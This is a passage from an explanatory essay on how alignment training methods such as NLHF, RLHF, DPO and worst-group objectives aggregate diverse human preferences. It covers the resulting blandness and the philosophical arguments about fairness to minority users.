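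The guarantee doesn't cover combinations of groups that aren't on the list. A policy could be unbeaten among women and among people over 45 while losing every comparison among women over 45, if they are a small enough part of both groups. The guarantee also doesn't automatically cover the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user, all of whom value one response at 1 and another at 0. One group contains the first and second types, and the other contains the second and third. If only the second type gets the good response, each group receives half of the utility it could have had, but the population receives only a third, because the second type counts towards both groups. Listing the whole population as a group extends the guarantee to it.

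### How much data does a small group need?

The number of groups has little effect on how much data GLHF needs, because it enters the error bound only through a logarithm. The size of each group matters much more, as it did for MaxMin's reward models. The bound for a group that makes up 1% of the population is at least ten times as large as the bound for the whole population.

The guarantee also covers just one prompt with a fixed list of responses. With four responses, six groups, 95% confidence and the KL limit used in the experiments, guaranteeing that no rival wins by more than 55 to 45 within a group takes nearly 200,000 comparisons from that group, according to the formula. A chatbot receives far too many different prompts for anyone to collect this much data on each. Developers would have to generalise from one prompt to another, which the theorem doesn't cover.

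### Coffee, and why the sky is blue

The experiments did much better than these bounds. Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the same ratings of four coffees that had shown NLHF lowering utility for several subgroups. They measured distortion within six groups, one of which was the whole population. A second study used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", two of them wrong. These are the results for whichever group did worst in each run:

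| Method | Coffee | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probabilities, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the best single lottery for that group would have given its members 28% more utility than NLHF did. In the coffee study, the worst-served group was better off with no training at all than with NLHF. NLHF and GLHF differed most for people over 45, women, and people who rated their coffee expertise as low. GLHF helped these groups without loss to the population as a whole, whose distortion was 0.99 under GLHF and 1.01 under NLHF.

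A KL limit kept both methods fairly close to equal probabilities, with any one coffee below about 73%. With a looser limit, NLHF did better for the whole population but worse for the same three groups, while GLHF's result for the worst-off group improved. The experiments therefore probably understate the harm that an unrestricted majority policy would do to people with less common tastes.

The main runs assumed that people always choose the coffee they rated higher. When people's choices were very unreliable (β of 0.5 or 1), a version of GLHF that compared random pairs did slightly worse for the worst-off group than no training.

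Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers about the sky while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style, and no people took part. The researchers combined separate ratings from the same persona into 1,497 artificial respondents. Five of the six groups were based on traits in the persona prompts, so membership probably predicted preferences better than a demographic label would for real people.

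In both studies, the researchers also picked some groups because their tastes differed from the population's, which gives a group-conditioned method more room to help. Comparing GLHF with the same algorithm without groups shows that knowing the groups made the difference. But the researchers didn't test GLHF against other methods that use group membership, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among everything a language model could write.

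### What it costs to condition on groups

GLHF requires data on each user's groups, both during training and whenever it answers. Brodkey and colleagues point out that chatbots with user accounts already have custom instructions, settings and memories of past conversations. Users may not want a company to infer their religion, health or politics from this information. The coffee study didn't place people in groups defined by traits they hadn't reported. A user who withheld everything would receive answers based only on the lottery for the whole population. People who most need to conceal a minority identity could therefore gain the least from the method.

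A policy that guesses which group a user belongs to will sometimes guess wrong. If the policy in the 60-40 example misclassified a tenth of each group, the larger group's utility would fall from 1 to 0.96 and the smaller group's to 0.9. The smaller group loses more utility because the other group's favourite is worth nothing to it. It would be better off if everyone got B.

Even correct labels can lead to stereotyping. Suppose 30% of users in the 60-40 example have some label, and two thirds of those users rank B first. A policy that is unbeaten in both the labelled and unlabelled groups gives B to everyone with the label and A to everyone else. Half of the people who rank B first don't have the label, so they still get their last choice. A sixth of the people who rank A first get B because most users with their label prefer it.

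Real labels are often no better than this. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models told to adopt a group's viewpoint often give inconsistent or overly stereotyped answers. Asking users what kind of answers they want would avoid some of these problems, though many people won't bother to say.

Tailored answers can also narrow what people see. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may reinforce the views users already hold, and they report calls to limit it. A proportional lottery, by contrast, regularly shows people answers that others prefer. Tailored answers can be false as well, because a policy that is unbeaten within a group will give its members a false answer if most of them prefer it to a true one.

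Some requests also need a single answer for everyone, such as a notice for a whole town or the rules of a shared workplace. For highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues often consider a neutral answer or a refusal safer than an answer that mirrors the population, although they caution that an answer that seems neutral can have a hidden bias. If the 60-40 prompt asked for a text that everybody would read, the policy could not give both groups their favourite, even with information about each reader's group.

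## Do these objectives make answers bland?

When one text has to serve everybody, the safest choice may be an answer that nobody objects to but nobody much likes. People often call such answers bland, but they also use the word when a model gives the same answer every time or uses mostly familiar wording. These complaints have different causes and can occur separately. For example, a model could repeat the same outrageous answer, or it could vary its answers but use a cliché in each one.

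### When the compromise wins

Suppose a prompt about a political dispute has a left-wing answer (L), a centrist answer (C) and a right-wing answer (R):

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45% | L, C, R |
| 5% | C, L, R |
| 5% | C, R, L |
| 45% | R, C, L |

C beats L by 55 to 45, because everyone on the right and the 10% who rank C first prefer it to L. It beats R by the same margin, so the unbeaten policy always gives C. Reward learning, which ranks responses by Borda score, also leads to C. Since L and R tie, C's Borda score is 0.05 higher than either of theirs, however often each response appears among the candidates.

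The two methods disagree in the 60-40 example. There NLHF chooses A, which the smaller group ranks last, while reward learning with equal sampling chooses the compromise, B. They can also disagree the other way round:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 42% | L, C, R |
| 10% | C, L, R |
| 41% | R, C, L |
| 7% | L, R, C |

C still wins both of its contests, by 51 to 49 and 52 to 48, so NLHF chooses it. But L beats R by 59 to 41, and this large win gives L the highest Borda score when candidates appear equally often (0.53, against 0.51 for C). Reward learning therefore chooses L, which 41% of people rank last. Neither method is blander in general, because which one chooses the compromise depends on how people's preferences are distributed.

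### Does a winner need enthusiastic supporters?

Voting reformers have long argued about Condorcet winners whom few voters rank first. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, so in the left-centre-right example it would eliminate C immediately. The same thing happened to Nick Begich in Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022. He would have beaten each of the other two leading candidates head to head, but he was eliminated first because he had the fewest first choices of the three.

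Supporters of instant-runoff voting say a winner should have a solid base of support, and a candidate can become everyone's second choice by saying very little. Supporters of Condorcet methods reply that a majority would vote to replace any other winner with C. Both points are fair, and which one matters more depends on how much people value C, which rankings don't record.

Suppose people on the left and right value their own side's answer at 1 and the other side's at 0, while the 10% in the centre value C at 1 and the others at practically nothing. The rankings then stay the same whatever value between 0 and 1 the two sides place on C:

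| Value of C to the left and right | Average utility of always giving C | Average utility of always giving L | C's share of comparisons with L at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 38% |

If people never make mistakes, C wins in every row, including the last, where it is a poor answer for nine people in ten. If they choose by the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 5, C loses in the last row, because people on the right care little about the difference between C and L and often choose L by mistake. C then wins only if the two sides value it at more than about 0.35, close to the 0.39 it needs to give the higher average utility. Noisy comparisons can therefore eliminate a compromise that hardly anyone values, under either method.

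Borda's rule has attracted the same complaint. Halpern and colleagues describe a classic critique that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones, which attract strong support and strong opposition. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a voting method based on grades instead of rankings, have argued that Borda's rule and Condorcet methods both favour centrist candidates. The first left-centre-right example fits their criticism.

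### When groups veto each other's favourites

A worst-group objective sometimes favors the compromise, C. Suppose the utilities are the same as before and the developer lists only the left and the right as groups. Tossing a coin between L and R gives each group an average utility of 0.5. The worst-group policy therefore always gives C if both groups value it at more than 0.5, and never gives it if both value it at less.

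The compromise is much harder to avoid when each group strongly dislikes the other's favourite. If each group values the other's favourite at −1 instead of 0, the coin toss is worth 0 to both, so the policy always gives C, even if C is worth only 0.01 to each group. In effect, each group vetoes the other's favourite, and what remains may be a refusal or an answer with almost no content.

Listing more groups has a similar effect. Suppose ten groups each have a favourite response that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else. The best lottery over these favourites gives every group an expected value of 0.1, so a neutral response worth 0.11 to everybody would beat it. A developer who adds groups to protect more people could end up with a policy that pleases none of them. Letting the policy depend on the user's group avoids this, as long as each user can have a separate answer.

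The proportional policy of Kim and colleagues is less extreme. In the first left-centre-right example, it gives C 38% of the time and L and R 31% each, however much people value C.

### Why training settles on one answer

A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards of its responses. A weighted average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so without a penalty, a policy does best by always giving the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the policy can vary its answers among them but gains nothing by doing so. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the best policy gives only one response even when the reward model perfectly represents a 51 to 49 split in preferences between two responses. NLHF also settles on one response in that case.

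One might expect the KL penalty to preserve some variety. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show how little it preserves. When a share p(y) of people prefer response y in a choice between two, the best policy under RLHF or DPO is

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · p(y)^(1/τ),

where μ is the reference policy and τ is the weight of the penalty. They report that developers typically set τ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises each side's support to a power between 10 and 100. The table compares the results with those of penalised NLHF, using a reference policy that gives both responses equally often:

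| Majority's share | RLHF or DPO, τ = 0.1 | NLHF, τ = 0.1 | RLHF or DPO, τ = 0.01 | NLHF, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 52% | 98% | 73% |
| 60% | 98% | 73% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

NLHF looks more varied than RLHF at the same τ mostly because its payoffs are on a smaller scale. They are win rates, which lie between 0 and 1, while differences in reward have no upper limit. RLHF with τ at about 0.4 would give nearly the same figures as NLHF with τ at 0.1.

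The reference policy can also remove variety. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case where training virtually disregards a minority's preferences. This can happen because the penalty passes on any imbalance in the reference policy. The researchers sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two responses. One response was often overwhelmingly more probable than the other, although the reward model's preferences were much more balanced.

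Length may explain part of this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each extra token halves the probability, a response ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less probable.

### Putting variety back

Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With the right weight, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so it matches the reward model's preferences. But most strings of tokens are nonsense, and rewarding entropy makes the model more likely to produce them. On OPT-1.3B, the first version produced largely unusable text. A second version, which applies the bonus only to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model, produced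 natural text. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B.

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the policy near the reference. Developers can then increase variety without changing how strongly the policy is kept near the reference. In one test, a model trained with DPO wrote stories about a doctor and often reused the same name, gender and family relationship. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, produced more variety but also many non-words. Splitting the penalty increased variety with much less damage to the text.

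More variety doesn't necessarily help the people who were losing out, though. With the fitted scores from the 60-40 example, a policy that matched the reward model exactly would give A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%. Everyone prefers B to C, so giving C makes the answers more varied but leaves both groups worse off than giving B would.

Changing the payoffs in NLHF doesn't solve the problem either. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, studied games in which developers transform the win rates before using them as payoffs. Many transformations still produce a mixture of answers when there is no Condorcet winner. But no smooth transformation can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target distribution of answers, even if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

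There is very little direct evidence on whether NLHF produces more varied text than RLHF or DPO. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports the comparison on text summarisation as a win rate, which doesn't measure variety. The three-colour test by Maura-Rivero and colleagues compares distributions of answers, but self-play gave more varied answers only when the simulated preferences formed a cycle. A more informative test, which nobody seems to have published, would use each method to train a copy of the same model on the same human comparisons, keep the copies equally close to the reference model, and sample many responses to each prompt.

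Developers can't rely on instructions to create a lottery, either. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts the favoured option was over a million times more likely than an alternative, a gap that the available temperature settings could not close. The paper traces the failure to training that teaches models to follow instructions. A developer who wanted a proportional policy would therefore probably have to make the random selection outside the model.

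### Why annotators favour familiar wording

Even when annotators agree on substance, they may prefer text that sounds familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias, citing psychological research that found people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to process.

To test for the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers used the probability that a pretrained model assigned to each response as a measure of how typical it was, then estimated the weight α in

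r(y) = quality(y) + α · log μ(y).

The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Some of this weight could reflect real quality, because typical responses may also have been clearer or better organised, which a correctness rating would not capture.

If the reward includes this bias, the best policy under RLHF becomes

π(y) ∝ μ(y)^(1 + α/τ) · exp(quality(y)/τ).

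Suppose the pretrained model tells one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. Without the bias, training would not change those odds. With α at 0.57 and τ at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the trained model tells the more familiar joke 94% of the time. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because the estimate of α came from average probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

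Zhang, Yu and colleagues note that typicality bias would remain even with a perfect reward model. NLHF doesn't remove it, because its preference model learns from the same choices. On the assumptions above, about 56% of choices would favour the familiar joke, so the unbeaten policy would always tell it. A worst-group objective wouldn't help if every group had the same bias. Typicality bias can therefore make answers bland even when no majority is outvoting a minority.

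Their remedy is to ask the model for several responses with a probability for each, instead of just one. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. When asked repeatedly to name a US state, models kept answering California or Texas. When asked for a distribution, they gave one close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Those frequencies reflect what people have written online, which may be quite different from what a model's users want.

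### How alike are models' answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the most prominent measurements of how similar language models' responses are. The researchers gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, sampled 50 responses per request from each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They converted each response into a list of numbers and calculated a similarity score for pairs of responses, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When responses to the same request came from a single model, their average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. When they came from different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word.

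*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity between answers to unrelated requests is too low a baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Among the original responses, pairs with different ideas had similarity scores of about 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The share of pairs above 0.8 in the original measurements was roughly two to three times as high. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

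They also read the answers to a request for a metaphor about time. Among 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The answers are very concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither paper measured how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers.

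Without a human baseline, it is hard to say whether models are less varied than they should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures variety against a target distribution and finds that some models are too varied on some datasets. Blandness is therefore not inevitable for every model and task.

In the Community Alignment survey, many people in all five countries preferred responses that expressed traditional values or emphasised economic and physical security. But Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model independently wrote four responses to an everyday prompt, the set included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one that emphasised security 30% of the time. Raising the temperature didn't reliably add the missing values, because responses can use different words to express the same values.

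Such sameness limits every method that learns from comparisons. If annotators never see a religious answer to a question about grief, their comparisons can't show that some of them would have chosen it. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked one model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, the two figures rose to 60% and 53%. Models trained on these candidates learned a wider range of preferences than models trained on candidates from 21 different models. Who writes the candidates may therefore matter as much to a minority as which objective the developer uses.

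Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request also increased measured variety. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so some of the added variety may have come from style.

### When everyone should get the same answer

If a question has one correct answer, a model should always give it. NLHF does so if most annotators recognise that answer, whereas a proportional policy repeats the other annotators' mistakes. Always giving the majority's answer removes errors as well as minority tastes, and win rates alone can't distinguish the two cases. Slocum and colleagues similarly report that their own method worked best when it gave the majority somewhat more than its proportional share, perhaps because some of the disagreement in the data was noise.

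A sensible policy would therefore vary its answers more on open-ended requests than on factual ones. Some evidence suggests that models already do this. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of responses fell steadily during RLHF, but stayed notably higher for creative writing and role-play than for mathematics, coding and logic.

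Convergence can do harm even on questions with a correct answer, because a model that has not yet found that answer needs to try different approaches. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem that can only be solved with coordinates. If 60% of the preferred solutions in training used another technique, the model might use that technique on every attempt and always fail. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a related effect in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. As a model settled on answers to the problems it had solved, its answers to unsolved problems also became less varied.

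## What does fairness to minority users require?

Each training objective leaves some people with less than another objective would, so choosing an objective means deciding whose losses are acceptable. Philosophers and economists were arguing about this long before language models existed, and each objective has a counterpart in their work. Most of them were writing about elections, taxes or constitutions, so their arguments don't always apply directly to training language models.

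### Equal say

The best-known argument for majority rule starts from equal treatment. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proposed four conditions for a vote between two options, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives roughly as follows:

1. The rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible pattern of votes.
2. Exchanging ballots between voters never changes the result.
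3. If every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
4. A switch towards an option never counts against it, and breaks a tie in its favour.

Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Since the result stays the same when voters exchange ballots, it can depend only on the number of votes on each side. An even split must be a tie, because reversing every vote would have to reverse the result but leaves the totals unchanged. If one voter then switches sides, the side they join wins.

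Dasgupta and Maskin extend the argument to more than two options. They prove that if any rule can treat voters and options equally, respect unanimity, give nobody a reason to lie and meet two further conditions, majority rule is the only one that does. The result does not cover populations whose preferences can form majority cycles.

On this view, the 40% in the 60-40 example are treated fairly because their ballots count as much as anyone else's. In a straight choice between A and B, a rule that picked B would have to give some ballots extra weight or favour B from the start.

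But May considered only rules that name a winner or declare a tie. Picking a voter at random and following that person's choice also treats voters and options equally, and each extra vote raises an option's chances. So equal say alone can't justify an unbeaten policy over a proportional one. A majoritarian can add that always giving A disappoints fewer people. It denies 40% of people their favourite, while a 60-40 lottery between A and B denies 48% theirs on average.

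### Adding up gains and losses

Counting disappointed people makes sense if they all lose the same amount. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, weighting each vote by the voter's stake maximises total utility. In the 60-40 example, each member of the larger group has a stake of 0.4 and each member of the smaller group has a stake of 1, so the weighted vote is 0.24 for A and 0.40 for B, and B wins.

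The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for judging outcomes by a sum of utilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain how it applies to AI. Harsanyi proved that the system's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities if each person and the system satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, everyone has the same factual beliefs, and the system prefers x to y whenever everybody does.

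The theorem doesn't fix the weights. To set them, Harsanyi imagined someone choosing for society with an equal chance of being any of its members, which makes the weights equal. In the 60-40 example, this person would choose B, which has the higher average utility.

The usual objection is that nobody actually lives all these lives, so one person's gain doesn't make up for another person's loss.

### The worst off

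John Rawls pressed this objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), using a thought experiment much like Harsanyi's. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes it as people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they will occupy, so they can't favour themselves. Unlike Harsanyi, Rawls gave them no probabilities. He thought they would protect themselves against the worst position, since they might end up in it.

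Rawls concluded that inequalities in income and power are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This principle, called the difference principle, ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

Worst-group training has the same mathematical form as Rawls's difference principle but applies to something different. Rawls applied the principle to a society's basic institutions, and he measured people's positions by primary goods such as income, wealth and opportunities. Disliking a chatbot's answers does not make someone badly off by this measure. The Pell Grant example from Siththaranjan and colleagues is much closer to his concern, because money and education are at stake. But a training method that used only ratings would have no basis for treating the poorer students as the worst-off group.

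Amartya Sen argued that primary goods are also the wrong measure, because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. He proposed looking at capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. Two people may receive the same guide to claiming a tax refund, but it is of little use to the one who struggles with the language.

Sen also defended a personal sphere in which each person's own preference should decide. A private answer about how to grieve seems to belong there. If so, the majority's preference for A is no reason to give A to anyone else. Sen showed that letting people decide within this sphere can conflict with following preferences that everyone shares. In his example, a prude would rather read a scandalous novel himself than let an admirer of the book read it, and the admirer would also prefer the prude to read it. If each decides about his own reading, only the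 admirer reads it, which both consider worse than only the prude reading it. To avoid this conflict, a developer could ignore preferences about what other people read, but annotators rarely say whether their preferences are about their own reading or other people's.

### Influence in line with numbers

The legal scholar Lani Guinier rejected winner-take-all elections because a majority of voters could take all of the power. In *Tests of Political Fairness*, Guinier treated proportionality and taking turns as central to fair representation, and recommended cumulative voting to achieve them. Under cumulative voting for a five-seat council, each voter has five votes and may give several to one candidate.

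Suppose 100 voters have five votes each, and 40 of them split their 200 votes evenly between two candidates, giving each 100. The other 60 voters have 300 votes, enough for only three candidates to reach 100, so the 40 are certain of two seats.

This protection wouldn't carry over to annotators who spread votes across five prompts, because each prompt has its own winner. If the 40 put all their votes on two prompts and the 60 knew which ones, the 60 could outvote them there and still win the other three.

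Another argument for lotteries comes from the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. The AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies his theory to AI alignment and defends some randomness in algorithmic decisions. But if every user has an equal claim to their favourite, Broome's principle seems to require giving everyone the same chance of getting it, which in the 60-40 example means a coin toss between A and B. A proportional policy instead gives everyone the same chance of being the one whose choice decides, so people with common tastes are more likely to get their favourite. That policy is easier to defend as equal influence than as satisfying equal claims.

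### Reasons that each person could accept

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it could reasonably be rejected by someone. He compares individuals' objections one at a time and doesn't add them together. In his best-known example, a technician trapped in a television transmitter room is receiving painful shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as the technician's.

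One crude way to put this into numbers is to measure each person's complaint as the gap between what they get and the most any response could give them, then make the largest complaint as small as possible. In the 60-40 example, this gives the same result as maximising the lowest utility. In two harder cases from the discussion of worst-group objectives, it does better:

| Case | Highest minimum utility | Smallest maximum complaint |
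|---|---|---|
| 60-40 example | A 29%, B 71% | A 29%, B 71% |
| The same, plus a 5% group that values every response at 0.3 | A anywhere from 0% to 70% | A 29%, B 71% |
| 99% value y at 1 and x at 0.2; 1% value y at 0.1 and x at 0.2 | Always x | x 11%, y 89% |

People who value every response at 0.3 have no complaint, since no other policy would serve them better. In the last row, each member of the 1% gains only 0.1 from x, while everyone else loses 0.8.

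Scanlon did not offer a formula, and he allowed reasons that have nothing to do with welfare, such as unfair treatment. The minimax formula still needs utilities on a common scale. Critics also dispute his refusal to add up objections, because it can let one person's loss outweigh slightly smaller losses to a million others. He allowed numbers to break ties between equally serious objections, but that doesn't apply to this case because the losses are unequal.

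In *A Matter of Principle*, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) extend the demand for justification to AI systems. They argue that telling a system to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, neglects the need to justify its behaviour to the people it affects. Because those people disagree about values, Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI systems with principles produced by a fair process. A majority vote on each prompt might meet this standard if the process had approved majority voting for prompts of that kind.

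A fair process needs to include the people it affects, or a good substitute for them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a proposal to have AI systems anticipate affected people's objections, but reports that simulations by language models still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. Developers therefore can't yet rely on simulated minority users to represent real ones.

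### Does it matter if the same people always lose?

Suppose 60% of people win on each of 100 prompts. The policy's overall win rate is then 60%, whether or not the same people win on every prompt. If they do, the other 40% never win. If the winners are a new random 60% for each prompt, nearly everyone wins on about 60 prompts, and about one person in a thousand wins on fewer than 45.

In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, Guinier argues that the assumptions behind majority rule fail when the same majority wins everywhere. People who lose in one district can normally hope that like-minded representatives from another will speak for them, but a group that is outvoted in every district has no such representatives.

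The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2008), in *The Constitution of Equality*, argues that persistent minorities weaken democracy's authority. In his *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he bases both the authority of democracy and its limits on public equality, which a democratic assembly achieves by giving each person an equal say. His argument therefore doesn't require majoritarians to give up equality to protect minorities.

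Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that people with equal votes can have very unequal power, because a member of a permanent majority benefits from having many allies even though each ally has just one vote. A majoritarian could reply that members of a persistent minority have the same vote as everyone else and lose only because fewer people agree with them, but in Abizadeh's view this overlooks the power of numbers.

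The comparison with democracy also assumes that annotators have some authority over users. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, thinks annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the developer agrees to be bound by their choices. A convenience sample doesn't meet the first condition. Coyne also notes that people often accept majority decisions they disagree with, particularly when votes on many issues give them other chances to win. A persistent minority doesn't have those other chances.

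For a strict utilitarian, it matters whether the same people keep losing only because of the effects, such as resentment or people giving up on a useful tool. Guinier and Christiano think it matters in itself. Better data could show how often the same people lose, but could not settle whether that matters apart from its effects.

### Should a wish for false or harmful answers count?

If most members of a group prefer a false answer, protecting their preferences means misinforming them. Harsanyi partly avoided this problem by counting the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. He also excluded preferences that come from malice, envy or sadism. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences".

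In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose filtering the model's behaviour instead. They aim for a competent model that stays within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's different values would shape its answers only within those limits. They argue that ratings are a poor guide to accuracy because people say they want the truth but tend to reward answers that agree with them.

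Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority rule only when each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Kazeev and Phan give evidence of systematic error, such as surveys in rich countries where the typical respondent underestimates how many of the world's children have been vaccinated. On questions like that, adding annotators can make the majority more likely to be wrong.

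Coyne distinguishes between annotators' evidence and their authority. On a factual question, annotators provide evidence, and a developer may overrule them if better evidence is available. On a question of taste, they may have authority without being right about anything. Coyne recommends collecting these judgments separately, because asking only which response is better mixes them.

Filtering can also protect minorities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most annotators don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, a model trained on their judgments will almost certainly do harm. They suggest, among other remedies, choosing annotators from the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm.

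Whoever runs the filter could dismiss a minority's religion or politics as error. To guard against this, Kazeev and Phan say developers should check accuracy against external tests, such as forecasting scores, and leave legitimate disagreements about values open. This works reasonably well for factual questions such as vaccination rates. Lawfulness is harder to defend as a limit, because some governments outlaw a minority's religion or relationships. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that unjust laws are a separate problem, and say they aim to stop models from helping with crimes like fraud and bribery. A persecuted group would still need to know which laws a developer intends to respect.

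### Do strong or expensive tastes deserve extra weight?

*MixDPO* (2026) notes that people's preferences differ in strength, but methods for learning from diverse preferences generally treat them as equally strong. Measuring strength would bring training closer to Harsanyi's ideal, but it could also reward people for being hard to please. In the 60-40 example, B has the higher average utility only because the larger group is fairly happy with it. If that group valued B at less than a third, A would have the higher average, even with everyone's ranking unchanged.

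Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to equalising welfare. Someone who cultivates a taste for champagne needs more money than a beer drinker to be equally satisfied, and Dworkin denied that this entitles them to more. Rawls likewise held that people are responsible for adjusting their aims to their fair share of resources. G. A. Cohen replied that many people never chose their expensive tastes and can't easily give them up, so making them bear the whole cost can be unfair.

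For a language model, a taste is expensive when satisfying it makes other people's answers worse. A taste for answers in verse has almost no effect on other users if the model can answer each user separately, but it makes their answers much worse if everyone gets the same text. The reason for a preference may also matter. One user may want short sentences for their elegance, and another because of a reading disability. Even if their ratings are identical, Sen's approach gives the second user a stronger claim, because sentence length affects whether that person can use the answer at all.

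Ratings can also understate what people are missing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that preferences can adapt to oppressive conditions. Similarly, speakers of a language that models handle badly may have learned to expect little and rate a poor answer generously. Counting only the strength of preferences would then direct improvements towards people with higher expectations.

If strong preferences get extra weight, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Guinier's cumulative voting limits this by giving each voter a fixed number of votes, so putting more on one choice leaves fewer for the others. This shows what matters most to each person, but not whether one person cares more than another.

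### Who may draw the groups?

A developer who draws the groups can decide which option wins. Suppose 40 of 100 people prefer B and the developer divides everyone into five groups of 20. If three groups each contain 11 people who prefer B and the other seven are in the remaining two groups, B has a majority in three of the five groups and wins when each group gets one vote. If every group instead contains eight people who prefer B, B loses in all five.

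Guinier raised this concern about electoral districts drawn to have Black or Latino majorities. She preferred cumulative voting because it lets voters form their own groups, which can change from one election to the next. The equivalent for a language model would be to let users say which preferences they share, or to define groups by who keeps losing.

The objection is that these groups may have little moral importance. People who dislike bullet points might lose as often as members of a religious minority, but few would say the two groups suffer the same injustice. Recognised categories such as race and religion are useful because people have faced discrimination on those grounds before. A developer who refused to use them might never notice that a model served people in one of those categories badly. It seems reasonable to use them to look for harm without assuming that everyone in a category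 wants the same answer.

Contractualists can avoid some of the problem because they count each person's objection even if no group supports it. But developers can't consult hundreds of millions of users individually, so they must decide whose objections are typical. Coyne notes that weighting annotators' judgments by group may be appropriate if the annotators are there to provide evidence or exercise authority, but probably isn't if they are only meant to apply the designers' own standards.

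### Is a preference the right thing to protect?

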